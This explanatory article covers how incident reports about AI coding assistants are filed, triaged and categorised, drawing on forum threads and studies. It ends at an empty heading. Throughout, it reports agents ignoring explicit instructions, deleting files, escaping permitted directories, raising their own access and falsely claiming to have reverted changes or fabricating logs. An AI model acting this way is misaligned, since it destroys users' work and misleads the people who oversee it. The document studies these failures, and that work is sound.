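# How user-filed incident reports about AI assistants are classified and what they show

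## What an incident report about an AI assistant is, and where users file one

An incident report about an AI assistant is a written account of one occasion when the assistant did, or nearly did, something harmful or unauthorised. An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers a user's requests or carries out tasks for them. Users file these reports with the company behind the product, on public forums, on social media and with independent databases. Developers use them to find faults, and researchers use them to study how assistants fail outside the laboratory. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 67 involve coding agents, more than any other group.

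Developers also publish incidents that they found themselves. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes six that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, all from systems still under development. A company can consult its own logs when writing such an account, while a user mostly has to rely on what is on the screen, any damaged files and their memory of what they typed.

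### A case from the Cursor forum

On 18 November 2025 a user of Cursor, a code editor for programming with AI, posted a complaint titled *Bug Report* on the company's forum. The user had asked for a small feature, a flag to switch off commits to GitHub. By the user's account, Cursor's assistant built it at once, without explaining its approach or asking for approval, and changed a shell script, the Python back end and two HTML templates. It then tried to undo its own edits with the command `git checkout HEAD --`. Git, which most programmers use to keep the history of their code, stores a version of a file only when the programmer commits it. The command overwrites files with their last committed version without a confirmation prompt, so it removes both the assistant's changes and anything the user has written in those files since the last commit. The user had typed "DO NOT MAKE ANY CHANGES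 WITHOUT PERMISSION", and complained that the assistant kept making changes after that.

The product in this case is an agent, an AI assistant that can use tools to run commands and edit files as well as write answers. Its model, Composer-1, produces text, including the commands. The software that gives the model tools, context and permission checks is the scaffolding. Some developers call it the harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely the field uses both words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A user who complains about an agent is also judging both, because the user can see that files have changed but can't easily tell whether the model produced a bad command, the scaffolding failed to block it, or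 both.

The line in capitals was an instruction, which the model receives as text and may or may not follow. Cursor also controls permission through a setting called Terminal Command Approval. When it is set to "Ask Every Time", the scaffolding should hold each command until the user agrees, whatever the model has produced. The user did not say how it was set.

A member of Cursor's staff replied that this was a serious safety issue, escalated it as high priority and asked about the setting. The staff member also asked for the session's request IDs, which presumably let the company find its own trace of the session, and whether the user had worked in the editor or from the command line in headless mode, without the interactive screen. The post did not include a transcript, the record of a session's messages, tool calls and results, so forum readers could not check the story. The user did not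 answer, and the forum software closed the topic 22 days after the last reply.

The post calls for some caution because an assistant may well have drafted most of it at the user's request. The body refers to "the user" in the third person and has headings for root causes and recommendations, while the steps to reproduce are one furious sentence in a different voice. If an assistant did draft the body, the list of root causes is a model's guess, made without access to the code that would confirm it. The post is also inconsistent about the damage. One passage reports "loss of uncommitted work", a later one says the assistant overwrote "potentially uncommitted work", and no passage names a lost file.

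### Incidents, hazards and flaws

That inconsistency matters for the most widely used definitions, which come from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so lost code that somebody must rewrite plausibly qualifies. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. On these definitions, the same assistant behaviour in the Cursor post is an incident if the overwritten files contained unsaved work and a hazard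 if they did not.

A complaint on OpenAI's forum more clearly describes a hazard. In *Codex Auto-Editing Files Without Permission in VS Code*, the user hani3 wrote that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had stopped asking for confirmation before editing files. The user called this unsafe but mentioned no lost work.

A flaw is a lasting weakness rather than a single event like an incident. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. In practice, a problem counts as a flaw if a second person can reproduce it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw with no victim. In versions 0.45.0 to 0.48.6 of Cursor, a user or a maliciously crafted file could prompt the agent into writing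 outside the folder open in the editor. The entry lists the affected versions and the conditions, and rates exploitation as highly impractical because it took deliberate prompting and the edit still appeared on screen for review.

An AI assistant can respond differently each time it gets the same request, so reproducing a reported behaviour means measuring how often it occurs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, reports violations of what it calls environment integrity, such as running `git checkout` or installing software packages, in up to 53% of cases on system tasks. That figure is the worst result on that measure and combines several actions. The November post is easier to believe because the behaviour the user complained of also occurs in tests, but the benchmark can't establish what happened in that user's session.

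The definitions do not fully agree. Longpre and colleagues count a real-world event as an incident if it resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, so an edit made against the rules could qualify even if nothing was lost. Perset and Aranda would call the same edit a hazard. Journalists use the word "incident" even more loosely. The Russian site iXBT, in *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), relayed an Axios story that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside specialists were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A large share of these came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the known episodes caused no real damage. A user's incident report can concern harm, a near miss or the symptom of a flaw, and the user often cannot tell which.

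### The channels

Users can report an incident with an AI assistant in many places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is filed. To judge a report as evidence, it is most useful to know who reads it, whether outsiders can see it and whether it includes the transcript.

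| Channel | Who reads it | Public? | Does the transcript go along? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | The developer | No | Depends on the button |
| In-app report | The developer | No, unless the user also opens a public issue | Usually |
| Customer support | Support staff | No | Only what the user attaches |
| Public issue tracker | Developers and anyone interested | Yes | Only what the user pastes in |
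| Company forum | Staff and other users | Yes | Only what the user pastes in |
| Security programme | The security team | Not while a fix is pending | The reporter supplies the evidence |
| Social media | Anyone; the developer by chance | Yes | Excerpts at best |
| Independent database | Its editors, then often the public | Often | Seldom |

Anthropic receives different data depending on how a user gives a rating. When a customer of its commercial products clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation. Its coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes also asks how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, an answer to this question records only the rating, so Anthropic can see that a user was unhappy but not why. Claude Code may then ask for permission to look at the transcript. If the user agrees, it uploads the conversation, the transcripts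 of any helper agents and the raw session log. It removes text that matches known patterns for passwords and access keys but leaves source code as it is. Anthropic keeps the material for up to six months.

In-app reports carry the most evidence. The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, which the company keeps for five years. The user can also have it open an issue in a public repository. But the command is off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so users with the same problem may have different ways to report it. Codex also has a `/feedback` command, and OpenAI's staff asked the user hani3 to run it so they could see the whole session. The user was working in an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, where the command did not exist, and asked how else to share the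 logs. Other users joined the thread, but staff did not reply again.

Customer support leaves the smallest public record. Tickets are private, so outsiders cannot read or count them, and the agent's maker sees only the parts of the session that the customer attaches. Anthropic recommends looking for real failures in the support queue and the bug tracker, which suggests that useful cases do arrive through support.

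Users also file reports on public issue trackers, which are lists of numbered threads attached to software projects, most often on the site GitHub. Researchers rely on these threads because anyone can link to them years later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites several complaints about GitHub's assistant Copilot. One user had asked it to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code instead. Another reported that Copilot deleted a project's core code and then said it had completed the task. Such reports are hard to verify, since a user who works on an employer's code has good reason not to publish a full transcript.

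Cursor sends users with bugs to its forum. The advantage of a forum thread over a private ticket is that other people can confirm the problem. In *Files being deleted without consent*, other users reported the same problem, and staff promised an update and pointed people to the previous version in the meantime. Forum reports can still lack detail. In November 2025, a user posted *Cursor Potentially Deleted all of my Files* after asking the agent to move a single file and finding everything gone. The user entered "no idea" under the steps to reproduce and asked staff to look at the server logs, because there was nothing to see on their own machine.

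Security programmes suit flaws that the reporter can demonstrate. A user whose agent wiped a folder once, for unknown reasons, has little to offer a security team. Cursor tells people to report vulnerabilities by email, not in public issues. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days. Its security team then validates the problem and determines how severe it is, and both sides keep the details confidential while the company works on a fix. OpenAI also rewards researchers for their findings through a bug bounty.

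Many users post about incidents on social media instead of reporting them through official routes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers incidents from such posts and links to each one. In one, a Gemini coding agent pushed code straight to a production repository against explicit instructions. In another, a Gemini agent edited a configuration file to raise its own access from read to write. The only evidence is what the user chose to show. People also post what is striking, so dull failures are probably scarce in such a collection.

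Finally, independent databases take reports about any company's system. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agent tools urgently need this kind of independent reporting. When a model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no company with a record of the session.

Choosing among these routes is hard. Claude is available on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products, such as Cursor. A user who loses files while using Claude in Cursor could reasonably report it to Anthropic or Cursor. According to Longpre and colleagues, even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where a report belongs, and developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report. One event can therefore lead to several reports or none. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared,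 only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same problem.

### Type, category and severity

Whoever receives a report has to decide its type, category and severity separately. Type is the kind of problem (model behaviour, software bug, security flaw or harmful content) and determines who handles it. Category is what the assistant did wrong. Severity is how much harm the incident did or could have done. In the November case the type looks like model behaviour, since Composer-1 produced the edits and the git command. If the user had set every command to require approval and the command ran anyway, the scaffolding also has a software bug, which a different team has to fix. The incident fits two categories, destructive action and constraint violation (breaking an explicit instruction). The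 severity depends on how much the user had written since the last commit, which the assistant did not control, so the type and category don't determine it. Losing a day's work would be serious. If the user lost ten minutes' work or none, the actual harm would be slight, though the potential harm would be just as large. The user rated the severity "High" and gave the category as a mixture of instruction following and permission systems, which conflates what the assistant did with the part of the product that failed.

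A later post on the same forum, also headed *Bug report*, shows how much the three can diverge. On 31 July 2026 a user restarted Cursor and found dozens or hundreds of project files blank. According to the local logs, the editor had written about 980 history snapshots within a few seconds, some 308 of them empty or nearly so, and the agent's first turn in the open chat came two minutes later. The damage was probably worse than in November, but if the user read the logs correctly, the type is a software bug and the assistant did nothing wrong, because it had not yet acted.

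## What a report asks for, and how reports are sorted by type

The user in the July case could blame the editor rather than the assistant because the local logs had timestamps. Few users look for logs until asked, so developers use a form to request details like these. On GitHub, a project's maintainers write the form as a short file in the repository and choose which fields reporters must fill in, according to GitHub's *Configuring issue templates for your repository*. Those choices limit how well anyone can sort the reports later.

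### The forms and their fields

Zed's *Bug Report (AI)* is a form only for problems with the agent in the code editor Zed. Reporters have to give steps to reproduce the problem and paste in details of their computer and their version of Zed. The form also has lines for the model, the company that supplies it and the part of the editor in use. Every report filed with it automatically gets the label "ai". Zed's *Report a bug*, a later form for problems of all kinds, has a single optional box for the model details, and its reports arrive with the label "needs triage". Users of the older form did part of the triage, the first sorting of incoming reports, when they chose that form, but Zed's staff have to pick out the AI reports filed with the later one.

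The table reconstructs Cursor's form from the headings in reports that users post on its forum, such as *Cursor agent asking for approval at each code change*. It may lack an optional field that these users left blank. The last column lists questions that people replying to posts on Google's developer forum asked users who had left out too much.

| Information | Zed's AI form | Zed's general form | Cursor's form | Questions on Google's forum |
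|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of behaviours | No, free text | No, free text | No, free text | No |
| Exact prompt | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mode | Part of the editor, not permissions | The same, optional | No | Chat or agent mode |
| Steps to reproduce | Required | Required | Yes | Yes, from a fresh workspace |
| Impact | No | No | Whether the bug stops the user from using Cursor | Whether Git tracked the project |
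| Model | Yes | Optional | Yes, for AI issues | Yes |
| Version | Required | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | No | Optional | Staff ask for a request ID | Session log or screen recording |

*Bug*, an anonymous rewrite of a filed report, suggests that Claude Code's form includes a "Preflight Checklist" in which reporters confirm that they have searched for earlier reports of the same problem. Zed also tries to prevent duplicates by asking users to upvote an existing report instead of writing another.

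No form in the table has a menu of things the assistant might have done wrong, such as deleting files or ignoring an instruction. Users describe the problem in their own words, so somebody has to read each report before counting it.

The permission mode shows how much an agent could do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six for Claude Code, including a manual mode, a mode that accepts file edits and a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the agent ran an unwelcome command in manual mode, the user probably saw a prompt and approved it. That approval may be weak evidence that the user wanted the command, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code vets actions itself instead of asking about each one, so the user may never have seen the command. Users can also write deny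 rules, which forbid particular tools. Anthropic documents that these rules apply in every mode, so an agent's use of a forbidden tool suggests a software bug.

The user's name for the mode doesn't always identify it. According to Claude Code's release notes, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks for approval from "default" to "Manual". It has also made auto mode the default for customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A user who reports being "in default mode" could mean either, and an investigator needs the version number to guess which.

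The version also shows which safeguards the user had. According to the release notes for one version of Claude Code, auto mode blocks `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes cloud infrastructure, unless the user asked to delete that specific set of resources. If a user lost infrastructure this way on an older version without the block, the developer can reply that an update would have stopped the command. If the user had the block, it may be faulty.

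Users often leave out which model they were using. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, erdem_inaga described an agent that removed large parts of Python files when asked to change a few lines, and a reader first asked which model it was. Knowing the model lets staff try the same task on a different one. Cursor's staff asked for this test in *System is making changes in Plan mode*, where an agent had edited code in a mode that should only produce a plan. If the edits recur with another model, staff have some reason to suspect the scaffolding, though two models can share a weakness.

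Steps to reproduce are useful for an ordinary bug, where the same clicks give the same result, but less useful for a model, which can respond differently to the same steps. If a model writes a destructive command in one session out of fifty, an investigator who repeats the steps ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that an agent in Antigravity, Google's code editor, had emptied files and that the undo button did not restore them. The person who replied could not reproduce this and asked for the exact prompt, the version and any logs. They also asked whether Git tracked the project. If it did, Git may still hold the lost code, which would reduce the harm.

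When nobody can reproduce an incident, a record of the original session matters most. Cursor's staff ask for the request ID from when the unwanted edits start, so users don't have to publish any code. Users can still pick the wrong ID. In *Agent Mode keeps asking approval for changes*, several people posted request IDs, and one seemed unsure, adding "I think". Only Cursor can look up what an ID refers to. Zed asks for the log itself, which anyone can read once it is on GitHub, and warns users to remove passwords and access keys before posting.

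### Issue #8549

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes at length from a report that a Claude Code user filed on 30 September 2025. The user was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on macOS and wanted to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The user's instruction was "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

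By the user's account, the agent edited `wrangler.toml`, a deployment configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to files, showed none, but the changes were still there. The agent had also added code that used `@aws-sdk/client-s3`, a library for Amazon's file storage, without checking that the library would run on Cloudflare Workers. The live system crashed with an error about `DOMParser`, a component that browsers have and Cloudflare's servers lack, and the user had to do an emergency rollback. The user also complained that the agent pushed code without waiting for anyone to verify it, and said that multiple hours were wasted.

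Al Hasan and Biswas treat the production crash as independent of the forbidden edit. The agent broke the user's instruction by editing the configuration file, but the crash came from the new library it wrote, which did not suit the platform. The user had asked for new code, so an agent that followed the instruction fully could have caused the same crash.

Zed's AI form would have captured the model, the version and the difference between expected and actual behaviour. It has no field for the user's exact words, and without them an investigator can't tell whether the assistant broke an instruction or made an edit that the user merely disliked. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public reports often omit the prompt, for privacy or because of the project's scope, so this report is better than most.

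No form in the table has a field for a false statement by the assistant either. A user can describe one in free text, but an investigator needs the transcript to find the cause. The agent may never have run `git diff`, or it may have run it after committing its changes, when the command would correctly show nothing even though the edit was still in the file. These are different faults for the developer to fix, though they mislead the user equally.

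The permission mode would show whether the user approved the push or had let the agent push by itself. Cursor's question would not have helped establish the impact, because a user whose production system has crashed can truthfully answer "No - Cursor works, but with this issue", the same answer another user gave when the agent asked for approval too often.

### Five types and who handles them

Complaints about model behaviour belong with the people who train the model or write its standing instructions, and software bugs belong with the engineers who maintain the product. A security team handles flaws that an attacker could use, staff who enforce the rules on what the model may produce handle harmful content, and customer support handles accounts and billing. Zed sends feature requests to a discussion board and support requests to the chat service Discord, but both of its forms give every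 other report the type "Bug". A complaint that the model ignored an instruction therefore gets the same type as a report that an icon is blue and should be red, which is the sample entry on Zed's general form.

A software bug can look like model behaviour. In *AI Assistant sees outdated files and attaches random files*, Dietrich used Claude 4.6 Opus in an assistant from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The assistant attached files from an unrelated project and seemed to read old versions of the right ones. Dietrich had not seen this with the default model and asked whether Claude or a setting was the cause. Dietrich was told that this was a known issue, especially when a setting called Codebase Mode was on, and that it also occurred with other models. If Dietrich had reported it to Anthropic as a fault in Claude, Anthropic could not have fixed it.

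Complaints about Cursor's approval prompts could also be mislabelled, because an agent that suddenly asks permission for every edit seems to be acting differently. One user who reported this had chosen the model Opus 4.5, while the user who posted *Cursor Is Constantly Asking Me To Accept Basic File Edits* had let Cursor choose the model. Staff told the Opus user that many people had the problem and suggested switching off a setting that protects external files, but the other user already had it off. A team that labelled these reports as model behaviour would probably have spent its time on the wrong component.

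The opposite mistake, filing model behaviour as a software bug, can lead a developer to dismiss a real incident. Engineers reasonably expect a bug to recur when they follow the steps described, and may close the report if it doesn't.

Mislabeling does the most harm with security flaws, because the report may end up in public. *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, which neyzo posted on a public forum, describes what looks like a security problem. If it was one, anyone could read about it before Google had a fix, and someone in the same thread asked the user for a session log, which could have made more details public. It is less clear whether the event happened as described. The person who tried to reproduce it failed, and another reader noticed that the date given, August 2, was still about a week away.

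Public trackers for coding agents contain few reports of harmful content. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, sorted 3,864 bugs in three such agents and found 7 in which the model produced harmful or disallowed content and 16 in which content filters interfered with a task. Users of coding agents are evidently more likely to complain that a filter blocked something harmless than that it let something harmful through. These counts don't show how often chat assistants produce harmful text, since users of those products have other ways to report it.

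Account problems reach bug trackers easily because they look like software faults. Weekly Project News summarises an issue from Microsoft's tracker for Visual Studio Code in which subscribers to an individual GitHub Copilot plan could see Claude and GPT models in the menu but not use them. They got an error message with instructions to contact an administrator, but they didn't have one. Engineers may be unable to solve this without help from someone who can look at the subscription.

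A billing complaint can also hide a fault in the model's behaviour. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a user asked Claude Code to set up cloud storage for a small development dataset. Claude Code chose a database costing $375 a month and gave no warning. The user found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, when about $30 would have been normal. A support worker who sees only the bill might refund it or refuse, and either way the people responsible for the model would not hear about the fault.

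### Most reported bugs lie outside the model

Zhang and colleagues collected all 6,051 closed issues labelled as bugs in the GitHub repositories of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent) up to 12 December 2025. They chose closed issues because these were more likely to contain a discussion or a confirmed defect. After they removed duplicates, tests, reports about obsolete versions and reports of problems caused by user error, 2,343 bugs remained for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI.

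How teams label issues affects these numbers before any research begins. Closed bugs made up 49% of all issues in the Codex repository and 8% in Gemini CLI's. The difference probably reflects how the teams label and close issues more than how many faults their products have.

Three of the researchers built the categories by reading 200 issues from each tool and grouping them, without a preset list, until no major new groups appeared. They then labelled the remaining issues, adding categories as needed. Each bug received one label on each of four dimensions.

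| Dimension | What it records | Largest group | Group closest to model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug type | The kind of defect | Functional bugs, 67.0% | None |
| Root cause | Why it happened | API and integration errors, 21.4% | AI logic and behaviour, 10.0% |
| Symptom | What the user saw | API and server communication, 18.3% | AI model and output control, 7.0% |
| Location | The part of the system | Tool and API orchestration, 37.6% | LLM reasoning and planning, 6.4% |

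An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and orchestration is the part of the scaffolding that passes the model's requests to the right tool. Among the other bug types, usability and interface bugs made up 17.9%, compatibility bugs 7.6%, performance bugs 5.9% and security bugs 1.7%. Users mostly reported trouble with connections, settings and terminals. The model accounts for between 6% and 10% of the bugs, depending on the dimension used to count them.

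That share is lower than the true share of the model's failures, partly because of the method. Zhang and colleagues count a wrong answer or misread instruction as a bug only if the tool goes wrong consistently on prompts with the same meaning, so an agent that deletes a folder once, for no reason anyone can reproduce, may not qualify. They also suspect that users report failures that stop their work but put up with poor output they can correct themselves. And because the study included only closed issues, it may have missed complaints about behaviour that nobody knew how to resolve.

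AI logic and behaviour was the root cause of 15% of the Codex bugs, 13% of the Gemini CLI bugs and 7% of the Claude Code bugs. A tool with many connection faults will have a low percentage of model faults even if its model fails just as often, and the repositories labelled issues differently, so these figures don't show that Claude misbehaves half as often as OpenAI's models.

Because each bug gets only one label per dimension, the labels for a report like #8549 would cover only part of the incident. Its root cause would presumably be instruction noncompliance, which Zhang and colleagues assigned to 145 bugs. For the symptom, they would have to choose between "unauthorized modifications" (38 bugs), which fits the edit to the configuration file, and "simulated/non-functional execution" (45 bugs), which fits the false claim of a revert. A third group, "silent/unauthorized actions" (41 bugs),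 is listed separately under security. Anyone counting complaints of unauthorised changes would need to add up at least two groups, and would still miss any report labelled for a different part of the same incident.

The permissions heading is also misleading, because most reports under it come from users who wanted the agent to be able to do more, not from users whose agent overstepped. Zhang and colleagues attribute 160 bugs to permissions and security. In 133 of them, the tool either had too few privileges to do its work or ran into a restriction set by the platform.

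The location figures are the least certain, because Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce the bugs. They inferred the faulty part from the reports, the discussions and any code users supplied. A user who blames the wrong component can therefore skew the figures, especially if no developer joined the thread to correct the mistake.

### Complaints in the VS Code tracker

*How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of issues, but the researchers sorted only a small part by hand. They searched Visual Studio Code's issue tracker from January 2021 to early June 2026 for words such as "Copilot", "Claude" and "LLM" and found 43,806 issues. The yearly number rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, when Microsoft built chat and agent features into the editor.

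Many of these issues mention AI only in passing, so the researchers labelled 300 by hand and trained a program to find the relevant ones. In tests, 79% of the issues the program selected were relevant, and it found 84% of all the relevant ones. It kept 25,227 issues. The percentages for themes come from the 169 hand-labelled issues that passed the filter.

Bug fixing was the theme of 49.1% of reports. This category covers reports that something was broken, such as an agent that failed to run or a chat that did not respond. Productivity was the theme of 20.7%, security of 8.9%, hallucination (where a model makes something up) of 2.4% and licensing of 0.6%. Rumriankit and colleagues conclude that people use the tracker mainly to get their assistants working and rarely to discuss the risks that developers emphasise in surveys.

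The main finding is plausible, but the small percentages are imprecise. A share of 2.4% is four issues out of 169, so if the sample was random, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. No theme clearly covers reports of an agent ignoring an instruction or editing the wrong file. Such reports could be classified as bug fixing, so the low figure for hallucination does not show that complaints about model behaviour are equally rare. Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 issues from other repositories specifically for safety failures and confirmed 547, or 3.3%.

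One person did the sorting and later repeated it without seeing the original labels. The two rounds agreed on 81% of the issues. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. It was 0.73 here, which implies that about 30% of the labels would have matched by chance. In the study of three coding agents, two researchers independently decided which issues to keep, and their kappa was 0.82. Comparing two people is a stronger check than having one person label twice, because someone who misunderstands a category will tend to misunderstand it the same way both times.

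Keywords did far worse. When Rumriankit and colleagues compared the themes suggested by keywords with those they found by reading, kappa was 0.18 for individual issues. The keywords for one group pointed to screen recording, but its issues were general reports that Copilot had failed. Two of the 25 largest groups consisted mostly of standard text posted by triage bots.

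## Failure categories: how reports are grouped by what the assistant did

Sorting reports by keyword works badly, so researchers who want to count failures have to read the reports or have a language model read them. They also have to decide what counts as the same failure, since one user may write that an agent "wiped" a folder while another pastes in the command and never describes the result. A category scheme lists and defines the things an assistant can do wrong so that different readers can sort such reports the same way.

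### Building the categories

Researchers can take the list of failure categories from earlier work or derive it from the reports. To derive it, they usually start with open coding. A researcher reads a report and writes a short description, or code, for each thing that went wrong, without choosing from a preset list. Many of the codes turn out to mean nearly the same thing, so the researcher merges them into categories and defines the limits of each one. Other people then use the definitions to classify reports independently, and the researcher measures how often they agree.

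Al Hasan and Biswas, whose collection includes issue #8549, used both methods. They narrowed 68,816 research papers to 185 about failures of models that write code, and took an initial list of categories from those 185. The list included copyright violation, offensive code and package hallucination, in which a model imports a software library that doesn't exist. The first author then open-coded 118 GitHub issues, noting what the user wanted, what the agent did, how freely it could act and what harm resulted.

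Reading the issues changed the list of categories a great deal, because the literature had no category for many of the most common complaints. In the finished data, ten papers cover copyright violation and six cover package hallucination, but each problem appears in only one incident. Two papers cover constraint violation, which appears in 221 incidents. None of the 185 papers covers agents that delete a user's files without authorisation, which happened in 134 incidents.

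The researchers added codes as they read and then merged related ones. For example, they combined infinite loops and memory leaks into resource exhaustion, which covers code that uses up a computer's processor or memory. They kept a separate category, execution looping, for an agent that repeats the same failed tool calls. A coder who sees the word "loop" in a report needs the written definitions to choose between the two categories.

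The resulting scheme has 33 types of failure grouped into seven broader dimensions, including system safety, security and privacy, functional integrity, and trust and transparency. The dimensions are less settled than the types. Al Hasan and Biswas list authorization bypass, which accounts for 100 incidents, under security and privacy in their table but discuss it under system safety in the text. Anyone comparing the dimensions would have to decide where to count those incidents.

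### From 16,586 issues to 547 incidents

The researchers considered 19 systems and kept the repositories of 13, including Claude Code and Code Llama. They excluded six agent frameworks because most issues in those repositories concerned the interface, the user's own setup or connections to other services. This makes the collection better for studying model errors but worse for studying faults in scaffolding.

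The 13 repositories held 16,586 issues. Three language models (Llama 3.3, Mixtral and a version of DeepSeek-R1) voted on which to keep, leaving 789. The first author and two other annotators read those and rejected 242, including setup errors, feature requests that users presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no effect on anyone's work. That left 547 incidents.

The filtering affects the categories as well as the total. The annotators reviewed only the issues that the models had selected, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that poorly documented incidents may be underrepresented. A user can report missing files in one line, but reporting that an agent seems to have forgotten an earlier instruction requires explaining the instruction, when the user gave it and what the agent did later. The models are therefore probably more likely to miss a short complaint about a forgotten instruction.

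### Agreement between coders

Before coding the main collection, the two annotators worked through 100 issues with the first author. They then coded two validation sets, of 30 and 39 issues, on their own. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93 for the set of 30 and 1.00 for the set of 39, where their labels matched the first author's exactly. All three then coded the remaining issues independently. When two of them disagreed, the third led a meeting where they compared the issue with the definitions until everyone agreed.

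These scores are very high, but the sets are small. Annotators who disagreed with the first author on 7% of issues in the long run would still match on all 39 about one time in seventeen. The sets also provide little evidence about rare categories. Data corruption, for example, covers 10 of the 547 incidents, so a random set of 39 would contain no case of it about half the time.

Kappa is also harder to interpret when an issue can have several labels. In its basic form it compares one label per item, so researchers have to calculate it separately for each category or treat each combination of labels as its own category. Al Hasan and Biswas give one figure for each set, which could hide a category on which the coders often differed.

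The annotators had also learned the scheme from the first author, whose labels they had to match. The scores therefore show that the first author could teach the definitions, which matters if other researchers want to reuse them, but not that someone with only the written definitions would do as well. They also don't show that the incidents happened as described, since all three coders read the same user's account of each incident.

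### Several labels for one incident

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Al Hasan and Biswas used multi-label coding, in which an incident gets every label that applies. One Claude Code report is titled "Claude escaped current directory and then denied doing it". The agent used a file path containing `../`, which refers to the folder above, to leave its permitted directory and edit files in another repository. Al Hasan and Biswas use this report as their example of authorization bypass, but the denial in the title also sounds like deception, so a coder could add that label too.

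The table gives the eight most common types, with shortened definitions.

| Type | What the assistant did | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operations | Irreversibly deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Got round an access control, such as a deny-list or directory limit | 100 | 18.3% |
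| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the state of the work and overrode rules set earlier | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claimed to have done or investigated something, without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a terminal log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented flawed or unchecked work with great confidence | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposed passwords, keys or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

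Across all categories, the incidents have at least 993 labels, an average of at least 1.8 each. Adding the counts for different labels can therefore count the same incident more than once. Al Hasan and Biswas add three such counts to get 189 incidents of deception, fabrication and false assurance. The true number could be as low as 86, if every case of fabrication and false assurance also involved deception.

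They also conclude that the three most common types account for the majority of failures, but the counts alone don't show whether this is true. The three labels could cover anywhere from 221 incidents (40%), if all the incidents they cover were constraint violations, to 455 (83%), if no incident had more than one of the labels. Readers could calculate the exact figure from the published dataset, which has the labels for each incident.

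The same caution applies to the researchers' counts of failures by task. They found 77 destructive operations in bug fixing and 65 in setup or configuration. These add up to 142, but the whole collection has only 134 destructive operations, so some incidents presumably count under both tasks.

### Behaviour and cause

Most of these types describe something a user could observe, but contextual forgetting partly describes a cause. In Al Hasan and Biswas's example, an agent relied on a documentation file that was eight days old and proposed replacing a working production system with redundant code. A reader can see that the plan was wrong and the file was out of date, but to say that the agent forgot something, the reader has to infer what information it had and failed to use. If an agent breaks a rule from an hour earlier, it might have lost the rule from its context or had it available and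 not followed it, and the user would see the same broken rule either way.

Al Hasan and Biswas also recorded causes separately. They attributed 244 incidents to "instruction prioritization failure", in which the model gives too little weight to the user's constraints, and 105 to failures to retrieve the right context. These causes nearly restate the categories of constraint violation and contextual forgetting, so they don't explain much. A developer who wanted to fix the problem would still need to find out why the model failed in these ways.

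The researchers are more cautious about whether the model or the scaffolding was at fault. In a sample of 15 incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffolding, but they call this result preliminary because public reports rarely include a record of what happened inside the agent. Because either can be at fault, a category such as destructive operations can contain faults that different teams have to fix.

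### Deception and fabrication

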